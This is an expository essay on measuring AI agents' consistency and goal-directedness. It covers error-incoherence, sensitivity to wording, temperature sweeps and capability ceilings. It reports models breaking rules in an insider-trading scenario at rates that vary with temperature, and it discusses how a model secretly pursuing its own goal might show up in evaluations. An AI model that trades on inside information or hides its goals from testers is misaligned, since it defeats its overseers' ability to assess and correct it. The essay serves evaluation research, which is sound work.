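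The Thinkingbox results show how large the difference can be for real models. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly equal averages, but about 70% of Astra's failures were on tasks that it never passed. The published counts imply that Astra's error-incoherence is at most about 15%, while Kimi-K3's could be as high as 47%.

Multiple-choice questions can reveal more, because there is more than one way to be wrong. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time. If it picks the same wrong answer in all its other attempts, its error-incoherence under squared error is 0.25. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, the figure is 0.5. Marking the answers only as right or wrong would hide this difference.

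An agent that always reaches the same wrong result, such as deleting a report it should have kept, gives more reason to suspect a competing goal than one that goes wrong in a different way each time. Testers studying an agent's goals should therefore record what it did when it failed.

### Reasoning length, model size and combined answers

The clearest finding in *The Hot Mess of AI* is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and, on the coding tasks, with the number of actions. To compare reasoning lengths, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them on average.

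Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers compared answers to the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. By contrast, telling the models to reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposing answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. But it would be hard to infer from those answers, whatever their average, that the model has a settled attitude towards disconnection.

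The findings on model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. This is one of the few experiments in which the intended goal is completely clear, but the models were thousands of times smaller than the ones people use as agents.

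Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If bias and variance contributed equally to the error of single answers, averaging 32 of them would cut error-incoherence from 50% to 3%. A model that seems erratic one answer at a time may therefore be part of a very consistent system. But Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is usually impractical for agents, which can't reset the world between attempts.

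They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures are likely to be inconsistent and to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Objections to error-incoherence

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this conclusion relies on an ambiguous word. The first version of the "Hot Mess" paper called the measure "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests an agent too disorganised to achieve much. A very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever make an error, but it would count as highly incoherent because at least 99.9% of its error would come from variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

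RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that the paper emphasised the exceptions. In the experiment with the bowl-shaped function, the small models had a large bias because they could not follow the path, not because they were heading somewhere else. Consistent error alone therefore does not show that a system has a different goal.

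In replies beneath RobertM's essay, members of the research team accepted part of this. One wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for advanced AI. The current version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Another member defended the work, arguing that two of the three main comparisons of size or intelligence showed more incoherence in more capable systems, and that the relationship with task length was "extremely robust". This member added that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would produce consistent errors, so the measure allows for that possibility.

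One of those two comparisons was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The survey shows what a few people think about coherence, so the evidence for an effect of size comes mainly from the artificial experiment and the noisy trend on hard questions.

Harder tasks don't necessarily raise error-incoherence. Under the formula for pass/fail tasks, if every task became harder to the same degree, success rates and error-incoherence would both fall. Error-incoherence rises only if a larger share of the failures occur on tests that the agent sometimes passes. A commenter on the essay thought the finding about length was trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are a form of variance, but the finding doesn't follow from that.

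*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a more serious alternative explanation. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while longer arguments can make several of them seem plausible. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, not because the model loses track of its goal as it reasons. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. The coding results are less open to this objection because coding tasks have no options to choose from, but longer attempts may also create more chances to break something.

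The correlation between length and error-incoherence seems well supported for these models, but its cause is uncertain. The measure is still useful for distinguishing repeated failures from scattered ones, provided that testers also report the total error.

### The same dilemma in different words

Most of these experiments varied the prompt slightly or not at all. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested directly how much the wording matters. They gave nine models three dilemmas in which an agent had to take or decline one action:

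- An agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. It can intervene immediately, or wait for the legal review that its instructions require.
- A technical-support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about data policies directly, or send a link to the policy, as the company prefers.

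For each dilemma, the researchers wrote five complete rewordings that kept every morally relevant fact and every number the same. They also raised the stakes in five steps, for example from a contained leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, or 2,500 runs per model and dilemma. In these runs they treated both choices as defensible, so they measured how consistently a model chose, not how often it succeeded.

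Some differences between wordings will appear by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of taking the action under every wording, the observed rates would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Libert and colleagues therefore subtracted the variance expected from chance, r(1 − r)/100, where r is the average rate at that level of stakes, and used the remainder to measure the effect of wording.

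Wording often had a large effect. At one level of stakes in one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking the action differed by 99 percentage points between two wordings. The largest gap was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and 88 for Kimi K2.6. Mistral Large varied least, with a largest gap of 46 points, and the other eight models all exceeded 50. These are the worst cases for each model, picked from 15 combinations of dilemma and stakes. But if all five wordings had the same true rate, a gap above 20 points would appear in a given combination less than 5% of the time.

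Some variation is appropriate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the fee was insignificant, but in only 2% when the upgrade cost half the customer's monthly pension. An agent that cares about the customer should change its recommendation in this way, but testers who calculated a single spread over all 2,500 runs would count the change as inconsistency. Before testers interpret the spread, they have to decide which differences between prompts should affect the agent's behavior.

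They also have to separate the sources of variation. Libert and colleagues calculated a "decisiveness" score, which is 1 if a model always makes the same choice at a given level and 0 if it takes each option half the time. In the data-policy dilemma, six of the nine models scored below 0.20. Libert and colleagues interpret this as the same prompt producing opposite choices about half the time. But they averaged over the five wordings before calculating the score. A model that always answered the customer under three wordings and never under the other two would score 0.04, although its response to each prompt would be predictable.

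An agent can also be consistent without choosing well. In the same dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered the customer directly, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference in 85–90% of runs. Both did well on consistency despite following opposite policies. In another set of runs, extra information settled what the agent should do, such as a report from the company's legal team that the documents contained errors. Claude sometimes insisted on answering from the documents anyway, and made the right choice in only about 72% of these runs.

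Libert and colleagues consider two explanations for the effect of wording. The model may have a settled policy that the wording keeps it from expressing consistently, or it may have no policy behind its choices, and sensitivity to wording is simply how it decides. Their data fit both explanations.

A score that stays the same across every wording can also be ambiguous. In a separate test, Libert and colleagues reworded a published scenario that tempts an agent into insider trading, and ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3 broke the rules in between 0% and 88.7% of runs, depending on details such as the company's name. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never broke them in 27,000 runs. These three may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise this scenario. Rewording can't show which, because every version has the same structure,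 so the researchers wrote new dilemmas for their main experiment.

Three scripted dilemmas with one decision each are a small sample, and a rewording that a researcher considers equivalent may contain relevant hints. Still, it is hard to believe that such hints could justify a 99-point swing.

### What 100 runs of one prompt leave out

The user's choice of words is one of the circumstances that a disposition has to cover, and repeating one prompt leaves it out. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 0.5 over all equivalent wordings of a task, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between wordings. A tester who can afford 100 runs could divide them in several ways:

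| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 points |
| 20 | 5 | 8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

These figures come from the same formula that gave the precision of a benchmark score, with wordings in place of tasks. A tester who uses one wording would report a standard error of 5 points or less, because results from a single wording can't show how much scores vary between wordings.

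Running 100 wordings once each gives the most precise average, but the tester can't distinguish an agent that is sensitive to wording from one that is equally erratic under every wording. Running 20 wordings five times each makes the average slightly less precise but lets the tester estimate both kinds of variation, which seems better for studying a disposition. The same reasoning applies to other circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as tool names or the order in which a database returns its columns.

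How testers summarise the results also matters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, using five rewordings of each task. They measured robustness to wording by dividing accuracy on the reworded prompts by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. Models differed considerably on this measure, though most coped well with simulated tool failures.

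But a ratio of two averages can miss a large effect. If an agent fixed 50 bugs under the original wording and 50 entirely different bugs under the new one, it would get a perfect score. Comparing the results task by task would reveal the difference.

### Different routes to the same result

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and safety, which they assess separately using twelve measures. They average most of these measures into one overall score but leave safety out, because an average could hide a rare disaster. They ran each original task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it, and compared the outcomes and the actions that led to them.

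Their measure of consistent outcomes turns out to be simpler than it looks. For each task, it is

1 − s² / (r(1 − r))

where r is the observed success rate and s² is the sample variance. With five runs of a pass/fail task, s² is always 1.25 times r(1 − r) unless all the runs agree. The formula then gives −0.25, which, according to Princeton University's *Methodology*, the researchers raise to 0. If all five runs agree, the score is 1. So the published measure is just the share of tasks on which every run had the same result, and an agent that succeeds four times in five on every task scores 0.

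Rabanser and colleagues divided by r(1 − r) to separate consistency from capability, but the two remain linked. An agent with a success rate of 0.99 on every task would score about 0.95, while one with a rate of 0.7 would score about 0.17.

Comparing actions is more informative about goals. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, regardless of order. Another is based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one run's sequence into the other's. If an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests in another, the two runs get a perfect score of 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

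Agents scored much higher on the first measure than on the second. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Part of the gap between the scores comes from how the measures are defined, since reordering the same actions lowers only the second score. But low scores on the second measure still show that the order varied.

The agents could still have had a constant goal, since the *Methodology* specifies that these comparisons use only successful runs, so both sequences in every pair reached the goal. Being able to reach a result in several ways is, if anything, a sign of pursuing it, especially if the agent changes its route because something is in the way. If its search tool breaks, for example, an agent aiming at the result can look for another, where an agent limited to that tool would fail.

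The effect of model size fits this interpretation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The researchers didn't test that explanation directly, but if it is right, some of the larger models' variation reflects greater ability rather than a weaker goal.

Rabanser and colleagues view varied routes less favourably and suggest that agents need more stable planning. The comparison of successful runs can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether unusual sequences fail more often. The study of desktop tasks gives their suggestion some support, since some plans failed more often than others, but an agent can choose a poor plan without changing its goal.

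The same distinction helps with an objection to *The Hot Mess of AI* that another commenter raised beneath RobertM's essay. The best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player might seem incoherent. A tester who compared each move with a single "correct" one would count the variation as error, but a tester who measured how well the strategy performs over many games would not. Testers should therefore measure variation in the result that the goal specifies, and treat variation in the steps separately.

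Sometimes, though, the steps are part of the goal. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that handles orders, sometimes checking the stock before it charges the customer's card and sometimes afterwards. Both sequences lead to the same result if nothing goes wrong. But if a fault interrupts the agent after it charges the card, the customer may have paid for something the company can't supply. A company whose goal includes never charging for missing stock would have good reason to count charging first as a failure, even in runs where the item was available.

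## What temperature changes, and whether the sampler is part of the agent

How much an agent's runs differ depends partly on settings that somebody chose before the test, and temperature is the main one. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, known as a logit, for every token that could come next. The sampler turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

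Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Dividing by T widens the gaps between logits when T is below 1 and narrows them when T is above 1. At T = 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Top-p, another common setting, excludes the least probable tokens from the draw.

Small changes to each draw can add up over a long run. Suppose an agent has to keep working for 20 steps, and at each step it either continues or gives up. If the logit for "continue" is always 4 higher than the logit for "give up", the chance of continuing at one step is 1/(1 + exp(−4/T)), where T is the temperature. The chance of continuing through all 20 steps is that number to the 20th power.

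| Temperature | Continues at one step | Persists for all 20 steps | Best-of-10 | All-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 99% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 8% | 56% | near 0 |

The model computes the same logits in all three rows, but a tester who required persistence on all ten runs would nearly always pass the agent at T = 0.5 and nearly always fail it at T = 1. Even raising T from 0.7 to 1, both of which researchers often use, lowers the average from 94% to 70%.

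Top-p can matter just as much. At T = 1, "continue" has 98.2% of the probability, so a top-p limit of 95% excludes "give up", and the agent persists on every run instead of 70% of them. At T = 2, "continue" has only 88.1%, so "give up" can still be sampled.

Raising the temperature can make an agent more persistent. If the logit for "give up" were one higher than the logit for "continue" at a single step, the agent would always quit there under greedy decoding, but would continue 27% of the time at T = 1 and 38% at T = 2. A higher temperature lowers the probability of the most likely option, whether or not that option serves the goal.

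### What a greedy run can show

If an agent's runs were deterministic, its success rate p on any task would be either 0 or 1. Best-of-k and all-of-k would both equal p, so the choice of score would not matter, but the tester would learn no more from ten runs than from one. Fixing the seed, the number from which the sampler generates its random draws, also makes runs identical at higher temperatures, though another seed might give the opposite result.

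Real services often don't give identical runs at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, investigates why. A common explanation is that processor cores working in parallel may finish in a different order each time, which might change the sums they compute. The order of a calculation can change its answer because computers round intermediate results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first.

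Thinking Machines argues that the main cause is instead the varying load on the server, in a passage that the software developer Willison quotes. Computing a token, the company says, usually involves no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on demand. A different batch size can change how the computer groups its additions, and therefore the logits. An agent's greedy run may thus go differently because more people were using the service. The company released code meant to remove this dependence.

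Greedy runs on a shared server aren't identical, so a tester needs more than one. But the runs may not be independent. Ten runs during a quiet hour could agree simply because the batches were of similar size.

Even a perfectly repeatable greedy run may not be the agent's most probable run, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step without considering what follows. Suppose the agent's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full sequence has probability 0.3. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that sequence has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a sequence with probability 0.3, although the most probable sequence starts with B.

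The greedy run may not even have the most common outcome. Suppose that after A the agent is very slightly more likely to give up than to fix the bug, and that after B it always fixes the bug. The greedy run takes A and gives up, but at T = 1 about 70% of runs fix the bug.

### A sweep on an insider-trading task

Libert and colleagues also tested the effect of temperature, using the same insider-trading scenario they had reworded. A scripted history leads up to one decision, so every run starts from the same text. They tested seven models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each setting and top-p sampling turned off (top-p = 1).

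| Model | Runs that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, rising to 53.3% at T = 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, rising to about 30% from T = 0.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | between 59% and 76% throughout, drifting down as T rose |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% throughout |

How serious DeepSeek's change looks depends on the score. Its best-of-10 score, the chance that it breaks the rules at least once in ten trials, rises from 42% at T = 0 to over 99.9% at T = 0.6. This is the relevant score for a tester looking for a danger. Its all-of-10 score, the chance that it breaks the rules in all ten trials, rises only from almost 0 to 0.2%.

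The result also matters for how testers search for rare harmful behaviour. Many evaluators choose temperature zero because it seems the most careful setting. A test of ten DeepSeek runs at temperature zero would show no violation 58% of the time, while at T = 0.6 only about one such test in 2,000 would show none.

The rates at temperature zero are evidence that greedy runs vary. If greedy decoding were deterministic, each model would have broken the rules in either all 300 runs or none. DeepSeek broke them in 16 runs and Qwen3 in five, while Mistral's rate was far from both 0% and 100%.

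Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300 runs six times at fixed temperatures. The rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. Most of the variation, which they call a noise floor, may be ordinary sampling error. With 300 runs, chance alone would put the highest and lowest of six results about 3 points apart if the true rate were 5%, and about 7 points apart if it were 50%. Individual greedy runs also disagree with each other, which is more informative than the variation in rates.

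GPT-5's flat line may not be evidence about what happens when the temperature changes. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that the model's interface returns an error for any temperature except the default of 1. The sweep lists GPT-5 at all 11 settings without explaining how the researchers set them. If the forum reports apply to the version they used, the 11 points may be repeated measurements at a single temperature. GPT-5 would still have broken no rules in those measurements, but Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B would be the only two models known to have stayed at zero across the range.

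The sweep covers one scenario in one wording. Libert and colleagues conclude from it that their findings about wording don't depend on the temperature of 0.7 they used. That is plausible, but they did not vary wording and temperature together. If a model slightly favours one action under one wording and the other under a second, its behaviour would differ more between wordings at temperature zero than at 0.7, because greedy decoding turns a slight preference into a fixed choice.

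### Studies in which temperature mattered less

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of agents recommended songs one after another from a list of 48, each seeing how many recommendations every song had already received. Songs that happened to be recommended early attracted more recommendations, so parallel groups of agents with the same model and songs ended up with different favourites. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes agents' choices less random, but it did not make the results more predictable for the eight non-reasoning models when the list put the most recommended songs first.

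Each of those agents wrote only the numbers of four songs and then a yes or no for each. The 20-step agent was sensitive to the same change in temperature because it had many chances to go wrong. Hashemi and colleagues also gave every agent a different persona, with its own age, country and taste in music, and changing the temperature doesn't remove that source of variety.

In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, agents repeatedly chose between two opinions after reading what all the others supported. The probability of choosing the first opinion followed a curve:

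P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m runs from −1 (all the others hold the second opinion) to 1 (all hold the first), β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. The researchers compared temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in two models, on three pairs of opinions, and found no significant differences in the curve.

This is surprising if the sampler is the source of the randomness. If one token determines the answer and the first opinion's logit lead is proportional to m + h, the sampling formula gives exactly this curve, with β inversely proportional to T. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should then have reduced β to a fifth.

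The randomness probably came mostly from the prompts. For each request, De Marzo and colleagues gave the other agents new random names and shuffled the list. If a model strongly favours one answer for each list, the sampler will almost always pick it at any of these temperatures. The gradual curve would then reflect differences between lists. The desktop-task experiments described earlier support this explanation, since one agent remained inconsistent after the researchers set its temperature to zero and controlled for batching.

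Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, found that agents departed steadily but moderately further from the order of their to-do lists as temperature rose. They gave agents 500 different lists for a working day, and the agent repeatedly picked its next task until none remained. They then measured the edit distance between the agent's order and the list's order, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For GPT-4o, the mean distance rose from 0.20 at T = 0 to 0.25 at T = 1 and 0.32 at T = 1.6. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.30 to 0.35 and 0.41 at the same temperatures.

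In this experiment, temperature considerably changed the order in which the agent did its tasks, but it could not affect whether the agent reached its goal of completing them all. Newsham and Prince did not let the agent skip any task, so it completed the list in every run. All three scores for finishing the list would therefore be 100% at every temperature.

These results suggest that there is no general correction for temperature. Temperature has a large effect when a run depends on many draws, or on a few draws between nearly tied options. It has a small effect when the model strongly favours one option or when the variation comes from outside the sampler. Testers can't know how large the effect is without trying at least two temperatures.

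### The best setting depends on the score

A developer who tunes the temperature for the best result will choose different values for different scores. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that the best temperature rose with k, the number of samples. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for best-of-100.

If the runs on a single task are independent, best-of-k, the average and all-of-k all rise with p, the success rate of each run, so the temperature that gives the highest p is best for all three. The best temperature can differ between the scores when tasks are combined. For example, a low temperature might give an agent a success rate of 1 on an easy task and 0 on a hard one, while a high temperature gives it 0.7 and 0.1.

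| Score over the two tasks | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 40% |
| Best-of-20 | 50% | 94% |
| All-of-20 | 50% | 0.04% |

The high temperature makes the agent less reliable on the easy task but lets it occasionally succeed on the hard one, which is enough for best-of-20. Comparing two agents' best-of-k scores is therefore misleading if only one developer tuned the temperature for that score. A tester who reports all three scores should take them from the same runs.

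Some measures of goal-directedness depend on temperature by definition. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing. The prediction comes from an imaginary agent that pursues the goal imperfectly, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(b × value), where value is how well the action serves the goal. The score is the average gain in log-probability over a uniform guess, using the b that best fits the real agent.

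With two actions, if the agent picks the better one with a probability q of at least one half, the measure is

ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It is 0 for an agent that picks at random and ln 2, or 0.69, for one that always picks the better action. Suppose the model's logit for the better action is 1 higher than for the other. At T = 0.5, q is 0.88 and the measure is 0.33 nats. At T = 1, q is 0.73 and the measure is 0.11. At T = 2 it is 0.03.

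Changing only the temperature cuts the agent's measured goal-directedness by two thirds, or by more than nine tenths, while the model's logits stay the same. The formula is correct, because someone watching the agent at T = 2 will find its actions harder to predict from its goal. But whether the agent has become less goal-directed depends on whether the sampler counts as part of the agent.

### Treating the sampler as noise

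One view is that temperature doesn't change the agent. The 20-step agent favours "continue" by the same margin at every temperature, and a separate program draws the tokens. On this view, the model's policy is what it favours, and random draws mask that policy much as packing masks a glass's fragility, so the tester should set the temperature to zero to remove the mask.

The view has some appeal when an agent quits because of an unlucky draw, even though its logits did not favour quitting. It also explains why evaluators often use temperature zero as a neutral choice. But a greedy run is a poor way to find out which outcome the model makes most likely overall. In the bug-fixing example with A and B, the agent can give up on a greedy run even though most of the model's probability lies on runs that fix the bug.

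Greedy decoding also hides how strongly the agent prefers a token. A lead of 0.01 logits and a lead of 10 logits produce the same greedy token, but at T = 1 the agent picks the favoured token 50.2% of the time in the first case and 99.995% in the second. If dispositions come in degrees, a tester would want to measure this difference.

Someone who wants to study the model apart from its sampler could argue for T = 1 at least as well as for T = 0. At T = 1 the sampler draws from the probabilities that the model computed, whereas greedy decoding (T = 0) always picks the most probable token. They could also read the probabilities directly where the developer provides them.

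Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping these models at the default temperature of 1 because lower settings may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. If an agent gets stuck in a loop at temperature zero, that doesn't show that it prefers repetition, and the low temperature may be masking the goal it would otherwise pursue.

DeepSeek breaks the rules in more than half of its runs at temperature 0.6, compared with a greedy rate of 5.3%. A defender of temperature zero could still argue that the greedy rate reflects the agent's real policy, which is mostly to obey the rules, and that sampling corrupts it. Even if that is right, a company that runs the agent at 0.6 has to deal with the higher rate.

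### Treating the sampler as part of the agent

Libert and colleagues take the opposite view. They evaluate a "deployment configuration", which consists of the model, scaffold, sampling settings and tools. On this view, the same model can be part of several agents that behave differently, such as DeepSeek at T = 0 and DeepSeek at T = 0.6. This approach fits well with Popper's propensities, which belong to a whole experimental arrangement.

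Its main advantage is that testers measure the system people actually use. A tester who copies the company's settings can estimate how often customers will see a given behaviour without first deciding which parts of the system have the goal. The approach also avoids a double standard between machines and people. Random activity in the nervous system presumably affects what people do, but nobody tries to remove its effect before deciding what a person tends to do.

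The comparison with people isn't perfect, because an engineer can change an agent's temperature by editing one number, without changing anything the model has learned. It seems more natural to say that the same agent now behaves more erratically than to say that the edit has replaced it with another agent, particularly if the change is from 0.7 to 0.8.

A result for one configuration also supports few predictions about others. Testers often don't know what settings a model's future users will choose, and the same model may run at a low temperature in one product and a high one in another. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that a general claim about a model would need results from a representative set of configurations and scenarios, which they leave to later work.

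### Requiring the tendency to survive a sweep

A third approach treats temperature like the wording of the request, as a circumstance across which a disposition has to hold. A tester runs the agent at several temperatures and attributes a tendency to the model only if the behaviour persists across them. By this standard, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B have a stable tendency not to break the rules in the insider-trading scenario, whereas DeepSeek's behaviour depends too much on temperature to support a claim about the model alone.

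Mistral broke the rules at a fairly stable rate across the temperature range, but it behaved inconsistently at every setting, breaking them in some runs and not in others. The sweep supports the claim that Mistral has a moderately strong tendency to break the rules, but it doesn't settle whether a tendency of that strength amounts to a goal. As with rewording, a stable rate may only mean that the model has learned to recognise the scenario.

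It is hard to decide how wide the temperature sweep should be. At T = 10, the 20-step agent would persist in about one run in 28,000, and at a high enough temperature any model picks its tokens almost at random, so no tendency survives. This doesn't show that the model lacked the tendency at ordinary settings, just as a glass that softens when heated can still be fragile at room temperature. A sensible upper limit might be the point where the model stops writing coherent text, or the highest setting that users are likely to choose, but these could be far apart.

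The tester also has to decide how to combine the results from different temperatures. Across the three temperatures in the first table, the 20-step agent persists on 59% of runs on average and on 8% at the worst temperature. The average depends on which temperatures the tester includes, just as an average over tasks depends on the choice of tasks, and the worst result depends mostly on where the sweep stops. Publishing the whole curve of persistence against temperature avoids both problems and takes little extra work once the runs are done.

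A product's own settings are the right ones for predicting what it will do. For a claim about the model, a sweep over a realistic range of temperatures is better evidence than any single temperature, because it can reveal a dependence on temperature like DeepSeek's. Temperature zero is worth including in the sweep, but the case for using it alone is weak.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

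AI companies now make some of these choices for testers. Google's advice for Gemini 3 is only a recommendation. But according to Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature …*, those two later models ignore temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits the draw to a fixed number of the most probable tokens). Schmalbach reports that Google tells developers in its migration guide to remove all three settings from their requests, and that future generations will return an error if they are included.

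OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to models from many developers, reports the same change for an Anthropic model in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the three settings, but they have no effect on Claude Sonnet 5, though requests that include them still succeed. GPT-5 seems to reject such requests, since the forum users describe an error message.

An ignored setting is worse for research than an error. A tester could send requests to Claude Sonnet 5 at five temperatures, get similar results and report that the model's behaviour is robust to temperature, even though every run used the same sampler. Schmalbach notes that in software, a successful request doesn't prove that its settings still work. Published temperatures for models like these therefore need checking. For instance, De Marzo and colleagues list a temperature of 0.2 for GPT-5-mini,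 a smaller model in a family that reportedly accepts only the default.

To test whether the temperature setting works, an evaluator can send a short request that has several plausible answers many times at both the lowest and highest temperatures. If the answers vary equally at both, the setting probably has no effect.

Developers offer other controls, but none is a substitute for temperature. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an "effort" setting that controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers. A request to turn thinking off entirely returns an error on this model. Google suggests using written instructions to make responses more predictable. Both kinds of control may alter how much an agent's runs vary, but they change what the model writes or reads, whereas temperature changes only how each token is sampled. If an agent became more persistent at higher effort,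 the tester couldn't tell whether it had followed the same preferences more reliably or reached different ones by thinking longer.

The default effort level can also change between versions. It was high on Claude Opus 5 but is medium on Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic notes that the newer model tends to think more per turn at the same setting. A tester who compares the two models without setting effort would be comparing different levels, so the level belongs in the report alongside the number of runs.

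When a provider fixes a model's sampler settings, testers cannot set the temperature to zero or run a temperature sweep. Testing the deployed configuration is easier in one respect, because every customer's agent uses the same hidden settings, but testers have to trust that those settings stay the same. If the service adjusts its sampling from task to task, as one forum user assumes GPT-5 does, the temperature may differ between two tasks without anyone outside the company knowing.

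Evaluators can still run such a model many times and compute all three scores at the setting the developer chose. They can also vary the wording, tools, effort and order of information, which may matter more than temperature. But they can't separate variation caused by the sampler from variation caused by the server or the environment. For that they need open-weight models such as GPT-OSS 120B, which they can run on their own machines, where they control the sampler, seed and batch size.

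## Whether a failed run shows a lapse in pursuit or a lack of ability

Controlling the sampler, seed and batch size doesn't show why a run failed. The agent may have stopped pursuing the goal, or it may have tried throughout and found the task too hard. Best-of-k, the average and all-of-k usually count successes, so they can't distinguish these cases. An agent that fixes a bug in 72% of runs may be working at the limit of its ability, or it might fix the bug in 95% of runs if it didn't cut corners so often.

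Everitt and colleagues tried to distinguish a lapse in pursuit from a lack of ability by comparing what an agent achieves with its capability ceiling, the result it would reach if it fully used its abilities.

### Comparing an agent with its own ceiling

Their definition is

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the agent's expected return on the task, R₀ is the expected return of a policy that acts at random, and R_c is the highest expected return that any policy with the agent's relevant abilities could reach. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means that the tester has underestimated what the agent can do.

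In the task of building the tallest tower from two blocks, the return is the tower's height. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height. If two blocks are 8 cm and 8.5 cm tall, an agent that measures each once will rank them wrongly about a third of the time. Measuring each block four times reduces the error rate to 20%, and measuring each 25 times reduces it to about 2%. Measuring carries no penalty, so an agent that can average several readings has no obvious reason to stop at one.

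To find the ceiling, Everitt and colleagues gave the model a separate task, estimating the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that measures equally well while building a tower. Each simulation takes the true block heights from a real run, adds a randomly chosen error from the separate task to each, picks the two blocks with the largest resulting heights, and records the true height of the tower they make. The ceiling, R_c, is the average over 10,000 simulations. Picking two blocks at random gives R₀.

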